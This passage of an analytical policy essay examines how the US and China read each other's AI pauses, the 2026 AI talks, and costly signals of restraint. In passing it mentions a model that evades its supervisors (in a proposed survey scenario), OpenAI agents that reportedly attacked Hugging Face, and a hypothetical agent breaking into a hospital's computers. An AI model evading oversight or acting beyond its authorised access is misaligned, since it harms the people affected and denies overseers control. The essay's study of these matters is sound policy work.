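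A person who believes a rival is hostile will imagine a hostile mind when asked to take the rival's perspective. An American asked to see an American AI pause as Beijing sees it may decide that China's leaders would spot a chance to catch up, and may oppose the pause for that reason. A Chinese reader asked to think like Washington may remember Trump saying that whoever wins AI wins. Following the researcher's instructions may leave both more worried than before.

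In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective-taking can amplify conflict. According to the monograph, American observers tend to be egocentric, assuming that others think as they do, while Chinese observers tend towards "asymmetric, adversarial perceptions". Abbe wants the American national security workforce to learn to think more flexibly about China, but does not suggest that it stop trying to understand Chinese decisions.

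The contrast is rather flattering to Americans, since it describes them as making an innocent mistake and the Chinese as seeing enemies. The effect was stronger among Chinese respondents, which is consistent with this contrast but doesn't show what caused the difference. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and said it wants to stay ahead, so a Chinese respondent who suspects American motives may be biased, well informed or both.

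Reminding people of reasons to feel less threatened also doesn't seem to help much. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side can threaten the other without meaning to. None of these prompts easily reduced how threatened people felt.

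The first prompt matters most for AI safety measures, because Jervis expected states to feel safer when they could tell offence from defence. But thinking about that distinction is different from being able to observe it. The ABM Treaty made it observable by putting radars where a satellite could check them. Bell and Quek's result is a good reason to doubt that a press release calling a pause "purely defensive" would reassure anyone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that inspections would.

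### Whom does a costly concession reassure?

A costly signal is supposed to convince because a hostile state would lose too much by sending it. This assumes that different observers draw much the same conclusion from it. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this assumption with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Doves, who needed reassurance least, became more trusting, while hawks stayed largely unmoved, so the signal widened the gap between the two groups.

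Kertzer and colleagues see this as motivated scepticism, in which people welcome evidence that suits their beliefs and find fault with the rest. But some widening of the gap would occur even without bias. Suppose a dove thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival is peaceful and a hawk thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Both accept that a peaceful state is three times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. By Bayes' rule,

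new odds = old odds × 3

The dove's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or from 50 to 75 per cent. The hawk's go from 1:9 to 3:9, or from 10 to 25 per cent. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 50, though both read the evidence in the same way.

A motivated hawk would instead look for reasons to dismiss the concession, and might treat it as only 1.2 times as likely to come from a peaceful state. That hawk would then put the chance that the rival is peaceful at about 12 per cent. Both hawks remain unconvinced after one concession, but repeated restraint would move the fair-minded one much further. After three concessions, if each is fresh evidence, the fair-minded hawk would reach 75 per cent and the motivated one about 16. A developer hoping to reassure Beijing by pausing repeatedly would need to know which kind of hawk it faced.

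Americans also seem to weigh hostile and friendly acts differently. In a survey experiment on a representative sample, *Quick on the Draw* found that people saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as hostile, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If people judge AI the same way, a company that stopped training for three months could lose all the goodwill by ordering more chips in the fourth. This suspicion may be rational, because troops can return, training can restart, and wrongly trusting an enemy may harm a country more than wrongly distrusting a friend.

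Being ahead may not calm people either. *The Damocles Delusion* argues that feeling powerful inflates the threats people perceive. In its American experiment, rising power made people see more threat than declining power did, although the commitment problem would lead one to expect the side about to fall behind to have most to fear. It also found, in American diplomatic records from the Cold War, that a sense of American power was associated with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.

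The records show only an association, and officials may have talked about American power because they already felt threatened. Still, the experiment supports Zilan Qian's doubt that a longer lead would make Washington comfortable with slowing down.

### When the proposal comes from an opponent

People also judge a proposal by who made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger discussed this tendency, called reactive devaluation, in their 1991 article *Barriers to Conflict Resolution*. In an early experiment, Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for both superpowers to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed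 it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports the same effect with real peace plans. In the first study, Israeli Jews liked a plan written by the Israeli government less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

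The second study also showed that some citizens treat their own government as an opponent. Jewish hawks and Arab respondents each thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. Similarly, an American who distrusts Anthropic could think a pause proposed by Amodei would help China, while a Chinese reader could see the same pause as a trap.

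A third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposed them. This could easily happen with an AI agreement. People might take "a pause in training the most powerful models" as a limit on the rival country's largest laboratory if their own government proposed it, but as a limit on their own country's largest laboratory if the rival did.

Discounting an opponent's idea is sometimes sensible. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, explains that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, another party's support for it is useful information. Few pedestrians could work out how a nuclear treaty would affect the balance of missiles, but they could reasonably assume that Gorbachev had. Likewise, an American company knows far more than a Chinese official about how much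 progress it could make during a pause.

The same study found that people could overcome the belief that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own once they understood that a lopsided agreement was unlikely to be carried out. On this reasoning, a government that wants a joint pause should explain that the terms suit its rival because the rival would otherwise abandon them, though this is an awkward argument for a president to make.

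In *Concessions for Concessions' Sake*, researchers showed a representative sample of Jewish Israelis the same settlement, described as a negotiating defeat for either Israel or the Palestinians. The description strongly influenced approval, though the effect depended on whether the researchers had first stirred up indignation. According to a University of Hong Kong summary of his trade-war experiment, Kai Quek identified ways of describing a retreat as a win that would make backing down less damaging for the Chinese government. When the United States described events in the same way, it could undermine Beijing's effort to calm the conflict, even if the United States was the one backing down. Leaders usually prefer to announce a victory, but an American president who called an AI slowdown a triumph over China could make it harder for China to slow down too.

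The Global Times's hostility to Amodei's essay could be reactive devaluation, but a single reaction isn't enough to tell. Stillinger and Maoz could identify the effect because they attributed the same text to different sources and compared how people judged it. Amodei also called on Washington to keep chips from China, which a Chinese editor could dislike whoever proposed it. A fairer test would give Chinese readers the plan without the chip restrictions and attribute it to Anthropic for half of them and to a Chinese university for the rest.

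### Protected by Iron Dome, and still hawkish

In *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford dissertation, Singer (2024) found that people in Israel still responded hawkishly to threats during the country's conflicts with Hamas, even though Iron Dome, a system that shoots down short-range rockets, had greatly reduced their physical danger. One might expect a defensive technology to make the people it protects less warlike, because they have less to lose from an attack.

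The dissertation draws on surveys and natural experiments in Israel, Taiwan and Britain. In a natural experiment, events rather than a researcher sort people into groups. The comparison can be convincing, but only if the groups were alike beforehand, which random assignment would have made likely.

The Israeli finding suggests that people want a forceful response for reasons other than the damage they expect. A family that spends the night in a shelter may be angry and frightened even if the rocket never lands. A missile defense system can therefore fail to calm the public it protects, regardless of how the other side sees it.

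We can learn little about AI guardrails from Singer's evidence. Iron Dome stops rockets fired by someone else, while a guardrail stops a company's own product from helping a user do harm. Israelis under fire also knew the rockets were hostile, whereas people judging a pause or an access limit have to work out its purpose. And because Singer studied the people Iron Dome protected, researchers would have to ask people in the rival country to learn how a guardrail looks from abroad.

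The nearest AI parallel to Iron Dome would be a defensive tool, such as a model that fixes software flaws before foreign hackers can exploit them. If Americans reacted like Israelis protected by Iron Dome, they might still demand retaliation for a cyberattack that did no damage.

### How to test readings of an AI pause

The experiments described so far used articles about an arms race, troop movements, peace plans and an existing nuclear deal. A direct test would describe an AI pause and change one detail at a time, most importantly who announces the pause, which country is ahead, and whether the other country joins in.

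Each respondent would read that one of two countries had told its companies to stop training their most powerful models for three months, after a model evaded its supervisors. The other would either stop for the same three months or carry on. One of the two countries would be four months ahead.

| Detail | Versions | What a difference in answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Who announces the pause | The United States or China | Whether people judge the same step more harshly when a rival takes it |
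| Who is four months ahead | The United States or China | Whether the lead changes the reading |
| What the other country does | Stops too or carries on | Whether a mutual pause looks more defensive than a lone one |

Two versions of each detail make eight texts, which the researchers would assign at random to people in both countries. They should say in every text that chip restrictions have not changed, or some respondents will assume they have.

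Respondents should rate preventing harm and gaining an advantage as separate motives, each from 0 to 10, because a person can believe in both. They should then say whether their own government ought to pause, speed up or do nothing, since someone may see a rival's pause as sincere and still want to exploit it.

Comparing combinations of conditions would be most informative. In a hypothetical result, Chinese respondents rate an American pause 6 for seeking an advantage when the United States is ahead and 8 when it is behind, but rate a Chinese pause 3 in both cases. Which country is ahead would then affect how they judge a rival's pause but not their own country's.

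Finding such a result takes a large sample. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold. They would need about 800 people per country to compare everyone who read about an American pause with everyone who read about a Chinese one. They would need four times as many, about 3,200, to test whether the effect of the lead differs by half a point between the two countries' pauses.

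Researchers could also ask about two imaginary countries, which would be less sensitive in China. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found that extra detail weakens experimental effects, and that naming familiar countries matters in some situations. Because the research question here is about particular countries, at least some respondents should see their names.

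Censorship is a harder problem. If Chinese respondents feel safer calling an American pause a trick, comparing their answers about American and Chinese pauses will partly measure their caution. Comparing two American pauses, one made while the United States leads and one while it trails, avoids much of this problem because the safe answer is the same for both.

### Would officials answer differently?

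Results from ordinary people might not predict how a government would respond to another country's pause, because officials, not voters, decide the response. Officials have intelligence reports, long experience and colleagues to correct them.

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to political elites and to members of the public. The results suggest that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the gaps in their attitudes came from the elites' basic characteristics, not from what they knew about foreign policy.

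*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) found that costly signals changed how members of the Israeli parliament judged another state's resolve, as they did for the public. The members differed in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy mattered more than their military or political experience, which again explained little. The study tested signals of resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a dispute. It is weaker evidence about reassurance, where a state has to show that it does not want a dispute at all.

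Officials also work in groups, but three large experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation. Mixed groups did no better than like-minded ones. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then changed their minds less when they received new information. A committee that has already decided what a rival's AI programme is for may therefore change its view little when the rival pauses the programme.

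Professional pressure also gives American officials reason to be careful about what they say. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and ran a survey experiment about China with nearly 500. Respondents' views were more varied than talk of a Washington consensus suggests, but many described "hawkflation" or groupthink, and about a quarter reported professional pressure. An official who thinks a Chinese pause is sincere may keep quiet in a meeting, and colleagues may take the silence as agreement that the pause is a trick.

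Officials can misread their own public too. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If the same holds for AI, some officials may reject a joint slowdown with China because they expect a public backlash that would not come.

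These results give reason to doubt that experts would interpret a pause correctly when voters would not. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese officials, because the officials in the Knesset study were Israeli and those Cerny and Truex questioned were American. Chinese officials work under a different system of promotion and punishment, and neither study can show how much that would affect their response to an American pause.

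## What have the US–China talks on AI shown?

The US–China talks of 2026 provide a record of the safety measures Washington and Beijing were willing to accept from each other, which surveys and experiments cannot. That record is harder to interpret than an experiment, where a researcher can change one detail of a pause and keep the rest the same. When the presidents meet, they discuss tariffs, Taiwan and chips as well as AI, and each government publishes its own account afterwards.

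### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington seemed to want a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Beijing seemed to see the talks more like earlier ones on climate, as both a technical discussion and a way to steady the whole relationship. If that is right, Beijing had a reason to keep talking even when the technical results were limited.

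In August 2024, a Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round of talks (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024)), but it never took place. Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision for him.

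Specialists have gone further than their governments. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes an unofficial meeting where experts from both countries built on the Lima agreement, compared what they meant by "loss of control", and worked through a scenario in which AI systems behaved inconsistently. Experts can discuss these topics more freely because what they say doesn't commit their governments.

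### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). A news agency's summary of the White House fact sheet lists aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI (Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*).

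Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and could begin within four to eight weeks. According to Quartz (2026), the two governments had still not settled in July who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China wanted technical talks rather than political ones.

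Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also correctly expected Washington to keep tightening its controls. Their explanation of the motive is less convincing, because a government that believes it is ahead could still want talks out of fear of terrorists and accidents.

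On 24 September, as Xi's visit to Washington began, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). In Beijing's more ambitious account of that day's talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)).

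By 26 September both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

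If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake, a quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident, but it would also reveal that the company had lost control of its agent. Officials in Beijing would have to judge whether the call was a cover story for spying, which would be easier if the two governments had agreed beforehand on what a caller should disclose. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system later.

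### A plan, a chip rule and a summit

Bessent described the next steps in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected the dialogue to help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that he did not say in the speech whether the incident channel was working yet.

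On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them there and use them over the internet, and the department wanted to stop this. Amodei had asked for this kind of restriction in September.

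China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two governments could not resolve the matter. Xi nevertheless broke nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published as *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

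When they met on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. The Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and United Nations reform, with no mention of AI.

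The most specific claims came a day later in Washington. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

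### Comparing the two accounts

The two September announcements match closely. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main passages of both. The November accounts are harder to compare because, by 20 November, Beijing had published a summary of the talks, while the American account consisted only of remarks by Trump and Bessent.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
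|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Dialogue (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits, next "by November" | The same, next "in November" |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Misuse (September) | Not among the AI items in the fact sheet | The two countries can prevent it together |
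| Human control (November) | Humans take part in military decisions | AI stays under human control, with no military rule |
| Regulation (November) | "Joint guardrails", but no global regulation | Closer coordination against safety risks |
| Chips (November) | Bessent defended the restrictions | Xi asked for disagreements to be managed; ministries opposed the rule |

Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026) reports that a White House fact sheet in September said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". Beijing's announcement used only "AI". Trump said in November that Xi liked "super intelligence", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting in the Global Times still uses "artificial intelligence". Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", not just the superhuman systems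 researchers mean by it, because "artificial" sounds fake to him. Both governments evidently know what he means, so the difference probably matters little in practice.

The difference over human control matters more. At a Shanghai conference in July, Xi had already urged all countries to keep AI under human control, so he conceded nothing new by repeating this in Shenzhen. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese summary does not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. The published record does not show whether Xi accepted the point in conversation or Bessent turned a general phrase into a more specific promise.

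Even if Xi agreed, nobody has explained how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If a general approved an attack on an enemy's air defences and an AI then selected and hit 400 targets in an hour, a human would have been involved without choosing any of the targets.

Each side can find reasons to doubt the other. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A rule requiring a person to check each strike would slow both militaries down.

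### Did the leaders agree on "minimum guardrails"?

On 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) announced an agreement. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, mentioned no agreement. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then admitted that they had not discussed what this meant.

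The next day, the guardrails were described as "joint". KJZZ found no details about what they would be, when negotiators would work them out or how they would apply. After the summit, Trump also told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

The claim of an agreement on minimum guardrails therefore rests on Trump's word. His statement is good evidence that the leaders discussed the subject and that he wanted people to know it. Xi's reported call for coordination on safety is compatible with such an agreement, but the agreement remains unconfirmed until one of the governments publishes its terms.

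Trump's promise of guardrails does not necessarily contradict his opposition to global regulation. He told reporters that the guardrails would be for "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi. A president can refuse rules from an international body and still accept rules in a bilateral deal that he controls.

Trump's language had changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was. Xi may have influenced him, but events at home may have too. NPR links the announcement to technology outages in the United States that had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. Voters in the midterm elections had also shown that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. The change is therefore weak evidence that Trump had come to see Chinese intentions as more defensive.

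### Can safety talks and chip controls go together?

Xiao thinks American policy contradicts itself. Washington says it wants to discuss shared dangers with China, but it treats Chinese progress in AI as a threat and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. Early in September, Xiao advised both governments not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue. The Commerce Department issued its rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

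Xiao also criticizes Beijing, more than in the essays on the security dilemma. China asked for substantive technical talks but had not published a clear agenda, so Americans proposed most of the topics. Xiao describes suspicion on both sides. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

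Bessent says competition and risk reduction can proceed together. He told CNBC that a promise to keep humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1972, when they limited missile defences while competing almost everywhere else. Rivals also need a crisis channel more than friendly countries do.

China's conduct also gives Bessent some support. Xi kept the appointment after the chip rule and promised more cooperation on AI. The possible Chinese retaliation that Bloomberg discusses involves rare earths and other minerals, not a withdrawal from the AI talks. But Beijing had other reasons to be friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option". Xi's hospitality shows that he valued his access to Trump, but it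 is much weaker evidence that he accepted the American argument.

Bessent weakened his case in the same interview by calling Chinese models dangerous, blaming them for any AI-based attack that people see, and saying that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, so the blame was at least too broad. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain that attack.

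If America's lead in AI is a safety measure, competition and safety are no longer separate. A Chinese official who hears this argument can conclude that Washington will treat each Chinese advance as a new danger and each chip restriction as a precaution. The United States can still operate a hotline with China on those terms, but agreeing on limits to the models themselves will be much harder, because one side would see those limits as part of the competition.

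The chip rule may not have been a considered message about AI safety. Trump's officials disagreed about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling it American chips, while Bessent was more hawkish. According to Bloomberg, the departments run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped draft the latest curbs. Xi could believe that Trump wanted cooperation and still expect Trump's officials to keep restricting China.

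### Do governments protect their position or avoid costs?

One explanation for the talks so far is that the two governments accept measures that leave their relative positions unchanged and resist those that might shift them. A simpler one is that they accept whatever demands little of them. Both explanations fit the dialogue and the incident channel, which demand little and do not change who is ahead. Telling them apart requires looking at measures that demand a lot but leave the balance unchanged, or demand little but are likely to change it.

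| Measure | Effect on who is ahead | Cost | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | None | Low | Both announced it |
| Incident channel | Almost none | Low until someone has to admit a failure | Both announced it |
| Exchange of general testing practices | Small | Low | Bessent announced a plan |
| Humans in military decisions | Depends on who relies more on speed | Low while nobody defines it | Bessent reported an agreement |
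| Limits on publishing model weights | Probably hurts China more | High for companies with open models | No agreement |
| Equal slowdown | None on paper | High for both | No agreement |
| More chip sales to China | Helps China | Sellers would gain money | Washington tightened its rules |

The effects and costs in the table are judgements, since nobody has measured them. The last two rows are the most useful.

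An equal slowdown would leave the gap between the US and China unchanged, so governments that cared only about position should be willing to consider one. Neither country has agreed to one, and Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests that he objects to the cost as well as to helping China. This is only weak evidence that the governments care about more than position, because neither appears to have made the other a formal offer. A country that is behind but expects to catch up might also see an equal slowdown as a loss of position.

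Avoiding costs does not easily explain why Washington further restricted chip sales and rentals to Chinese customers, since American companies would earn money from them. The lost revenue may be small, because Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence. Trump has also argued that China will make its own chips if America does not sell them. But he wanted China to have only older chips, which makes sense if he is protecting a lead.

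Counting a smaller lead as a drawback would make the simpler explanation fit every decision in the table, but only by adding the competing explanation to it.

The limits on publishing model weights do not settle which of the two explanations is right, but they may show why the dialogue has stayed vague. The September announcements mention only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors. The surest way would be to stop companies from publishing model weights, but Chinese companies rely on open models more than the leading American ones do. Beijing can agree with Bessent about terrorists and still regard such a ban as an attack on its industry.

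Both motives probably operate. The two governments have most easily agreed on measures that demanded little of them and did not change the balance between them. This conclusion rests on few cases, and several of the measures that seem to have failed may never have been discussed in the talks. An offer from either government to delay its own companies' models for as long as the other did would be a much better test. So would a request to inspect a military system, because keeping the promise of human control would then require a government to give something up.

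### Which agreements are operating?

By late November, the chip rule was the only new measure in this record that the American government had made a formal regulation. The safety agreements were at earlier stages.

| Agreement | Who has confirmed it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Both governments | Announced; the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but no record of a separate November session is public |
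| Incident channel | Both governments | Announced; no public confirmation that it works |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments | Work announced, no result published |
| Exchange of testing practices | United States | Planned |
| Humans in military decisions | United States | Spoken claim, with no published text or means of checking |
| Joint or minimum guardrails | Trump | Undefined |

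The missing session matters because the September announcements promised an exchange by or in November. The presidents' conversation may have counted as that exchange. If so, the Chinese government got political contact rather than the technical talks it had asked for.

The governments also had not settled the details of the incident channel when Trump reached Shenzhen. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on 19 November that they expected to do so in the coming days. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how the military promise would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

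As of early December, the next opportunity for talks on AI was the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month, where Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year. They also had to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce due to expire on 10 January, so they would again have to divide their attention between AI and other issues.

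## What would make a safety measure credible as restraint?

Most of what Washington and Beijing had agreed about AI by December 2026 consisted of announcements. A rival learns little from a promise alone, because a state that meant to exploit a lead in AI would make the same one. Some measures are harder to fake. Political scientists have worked out why, mostly by studying threats and arms control, and a few researchers have applied their results to AI.

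### When can a rival tell the difference?

Imagine two kinds of leading state. A restrained one would leave its rival's survival alone even if it could dominate it, and an aggressive one would not. The rival cannot see which kind it faces. Suppose the leader takes some step to show that it is restrained. The step costs m, and the leader gains g if the rival believes it. Writing R for the restrained state and A for the aggressive one, the step tells them apart only if

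m_A > g_A and m_R < g_R

The aggressive state then finds pretending too expensive, while the restrained state still finds the step worth taking.

Patell and Guest use a model of this kind to show why AI makes the condition hard to meet. In the model, a rival that expects to be dominated attacks before the leader's AI is ready. Suppose, to add some numbers, that this war would leave the leader 20 worse off, and that dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader gains 20 from being believed, because it avoids the war. An aggressive leader gains 120, because it avoids the war and also dominates the rival. If both would lose the same amount by taking the step, as with a payment of money, that amount would have to be more than 120 to deter the aggressive leader and less than 20 for the restrained leader to accept it, which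 is impossible.

A very generous gesture could even be a bad sign, because with these numbers only the aggressive leader would find it worth giving up 50. To reassure anyone, a measure has to burden an aggressive state more than a restrained one, or change what an aggressive state would do.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts signals into four types by when a state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applies these types to AI. The examples below come from that study, except for the chips held abroad, which Patell and Guest suggest.

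| Type | When the state pays | Does the price depend on its later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building expensive testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Years of accounting for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | AI chips held abroad, which the host could seize after an attack |

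One action can combine several types of cost. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because the lives they save in a war offset some of what the country spent on them. That makes its threat to fight more believable. To reassure a rival, a state instead needs a cost that it recovers by staying peaceful.

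Like the payment of money, sunk and instalment costs fail in Patell and Guest's model because both kinds of leader bear them, whatever they do afterwards. The other two types of cost fall only on a leader that attacks. Even an aggressive leader will leave its rival alone if it would lose more by breaking its word than the 100 it could gain.

The rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, since both kinds would accept the penalty and behave. It can feel safer anyway, because the penalty has changed what the leader will do. An aggressive leader, however, may be so afraid of losing its advantage that it would rather fight now than leave the advantage unused. If the penalty is large enough, that leader will refuse it, and the refusal will reveal its intentions.

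Quek tested how ordinary people respond to the four types in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. In the scenario, the threat's cost to Country X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Respondents then rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Type of cost | Average rating, cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
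|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made a threat clearly more believable only when the cost was reducible. Even a large instalment cost did not make a threat clearly more believable than one that cost nothing, perhaps because people discount what a country will pay in the future. These were threats by imaginary countries, so the results may not apply to reassurance. If they do, pausing training for a few days may not make a company's restraint any more credible than issuing a press release would.

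### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A government that sincerely threatens war loses nothing by staking its reputation on the threat, because it never intends to back down. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is seldom as safe, because a country that cuts its forces to calm one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others. Honest states therefore hesitate to make large gestures, but small ones are less convincing because dishonest states can easily copy them.

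Public promises also bind a leader less. Voters tend to value a reputation for toughness, so they may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Foreign governments could punish the president instead, but only while the country still needs them.

Yoder also points out that observers often cannot tell which of a state's aims explains its behaviour. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany attributed its aggression to a wish to reunite ethnic Germans, which other governments found less alarming than a wish to expand without limit. A pause in AI training is similarly ambiguous. It may show that a government is afraid of losing control of its AI, but a government that wanted to dominate the world would be afraid of that too. Even a sincere safety measure can therefore leave a rival unsure whether the government wants to dominate.

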